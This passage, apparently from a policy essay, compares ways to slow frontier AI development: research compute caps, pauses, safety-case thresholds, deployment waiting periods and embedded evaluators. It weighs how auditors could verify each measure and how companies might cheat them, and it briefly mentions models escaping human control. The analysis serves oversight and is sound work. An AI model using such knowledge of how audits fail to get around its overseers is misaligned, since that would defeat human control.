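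On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15%, the cap, could be using 21%, or 40% more than allowed.

A government can also turn a cap into a halt by lowering it to zero. Lifland and colleagues' simplest pause would require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. A looser version would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so auditors would not need to decide which research secretly improved capabilities. A company has less reason to disguise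 capability research as safety work if rivals can read what it publishes, although publishing could also spread dangerous ideas.

Safety research may be able to get more compute without slowing capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who limits both the services customers lose and how long any capability can be delayed. Within those limits, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. This suggests that Larsen and Dean's example gives too much of the freed compute to customers. But Gan's rule of taking compute from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, so a company following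 it would get no practice in slowing down.

### Limiting compute or judging safety

A safety case is a developer's argument, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Under a safety-case threshold, a company with a sufficiently capable model would have to convince outside auditors that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors weren't convinced, the company would have to stop development until it had dealt with their objections. Amodei wants a version of this in which officials could block dangerous models.

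With a limit on risk, safe work could continue. Lifland and colleagues thought in August that such a limit, enforced by outside assessors, would be the ideal system if somebody could run it well. Companies might then agree to use safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient, because this would lower each company's risk score. Their example was a limit of 1% existential risk a month for each company, which would still add up to about 11% over a year.

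Westover, who belongs to the same group, argues that nobody can run such a system well today because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgements while companies pressed them for approval. Westover also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. A rule about deploying models also does nothing about people who steal the method for building one. It might even discourage companies from testing a model on tasks where it could misbehave, which would leave everyone knowing less.

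Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts the common assumption that a promise to pause later is easier to get from a company than a pause now. The company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely do. METR's difficulty interpreting the evidence on AI research at Anthropic supports Irving's doubt.

Caps on research compute hold back a company with good safety methods as much as one with none, and they include no test for when to lift them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic would rather block the internal use of new models, mainly on the basis of risk assessments, than move compute away from research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo of the AI Futures Project rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would support whichever one is politically feasible but would prefer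 both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting benefits.

For now, the argument for a compute cap is stronger, because auditors can count compute much more reliably than they can judge whether a powerful model is safe. Safety cases would still be useful for deciding when to relax the cap. Auditors could spend a year grading them without the power to approve anything, then compare their verdicts with how the models behaved. This would give a government some idea of how often the auditors were wrong before it let a safety case end a halt.

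### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's September plan would check safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

The other measures depend on people like evaluators, although evaluators alone don't slow development. A compute log is more trustworthy if someone on site can ask why a cluster is missing from it. If officials later ordered a halt, evaluators could tell them which jobs to stop first and which employees could do it. New inspectors might need weeks to learn this.

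Evaluators could also help to define a halt. Irving points out that a company pausing alone can define the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects, and let other companies and governments adapt the definition later. Evaluators who watched that pause would know which parts were easy to evade. But they would need permission to share what they learned, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's report show that a company may have good reasons to refuse. A law could require companies to let evaluators report privately to a government agency.

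### What a later authority would learn

| Measure | Estimated delay | What outsiders would practise checking | What an authority could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5–5 months to automated white-collar work | Which models a company uses in its own research | How to take a finished model out of use |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks | The same, if outsiders have access | Whether a short ban is enforceable |
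| 15% cap on research compute | About a year | What all the company's chips are doing | How to reduce research to a chosen level, including zero |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | Whether a large run has started | What a company should finish before restarting |
| Safety-case threshold | From none to years, depending on the auditors | Claims about how a model will behave | When to let development resume |
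| Embedded evaluators | None by themselves | Whether a company's reports are accurate | Whom to call and which work to stop first |

The cap looks best in this table because it causes the longest delay and puts the most of what a halt would need into practice. It also requires the most checking, so a government might have to start with evaluators and a waiting period while auditors learn to read the logs. Larsen and Dean argue that lawmakers could write a later rule faster if companies had already built and tested the disclosure process.

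None of these measures would give anyone practice at checking a rival country. American auditors could read an American company's logs and question its staff, and a court could punish the company for lying. Chinese inspectors would have much less reason to trust the logs, and would want independent monitoring devices, which engineers are still developing. A domestic cap could still provide real data centres for testing those devices.

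### False comfort

Small restraints could make people feel safer than they are. Westover fears that safety cases would let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and auditors approve 95% of the safe models and 60% of the dangerous ones. About 6.6% of approved models would be dangerous, compared with 10% before the audit, but the public might assume that every approved model was safe.

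Mowshowitz objects more broadly that Amodei's strategy makes sense only if excellent management and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If they can't, a better-run company is still building something that nobody can control, and its visible caution may persuade officials not to intervene.

A restraint that costs a company little is a weak signal to its rivals. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after it announced the delay. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

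In reply, supporters can point out that people are less likely to overestimate a restraint when its effect is quantified. Lifland published estimates for Anthropic's measures the day after Amodei's essay, and Gould and Bostock followed a day later. Their title makes clear that a 60-day wait isn't a solution. Approval of a safety case provides no comparable figure, so the objection is stronger against safety cases than against waiting periods or caps.

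Refusing small steps might not lead to a larger one either. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) shares Mowshowitz's worry that unprepared policymakers will choose a flawed method. Leicht considers a pause a blunder and Westover wants an international ban, but both want people to work on the mechanisms now.

A government could reduce the risk that small restraints give false comfort by publishing how long each one is expected to delay AI development and setting a date to reconsider how strict it should be. The rules could also require each company to halt all capability research for two days every three months while evaluators compare its logs with what its chips are doing. This would take about 2% of the company's research time.
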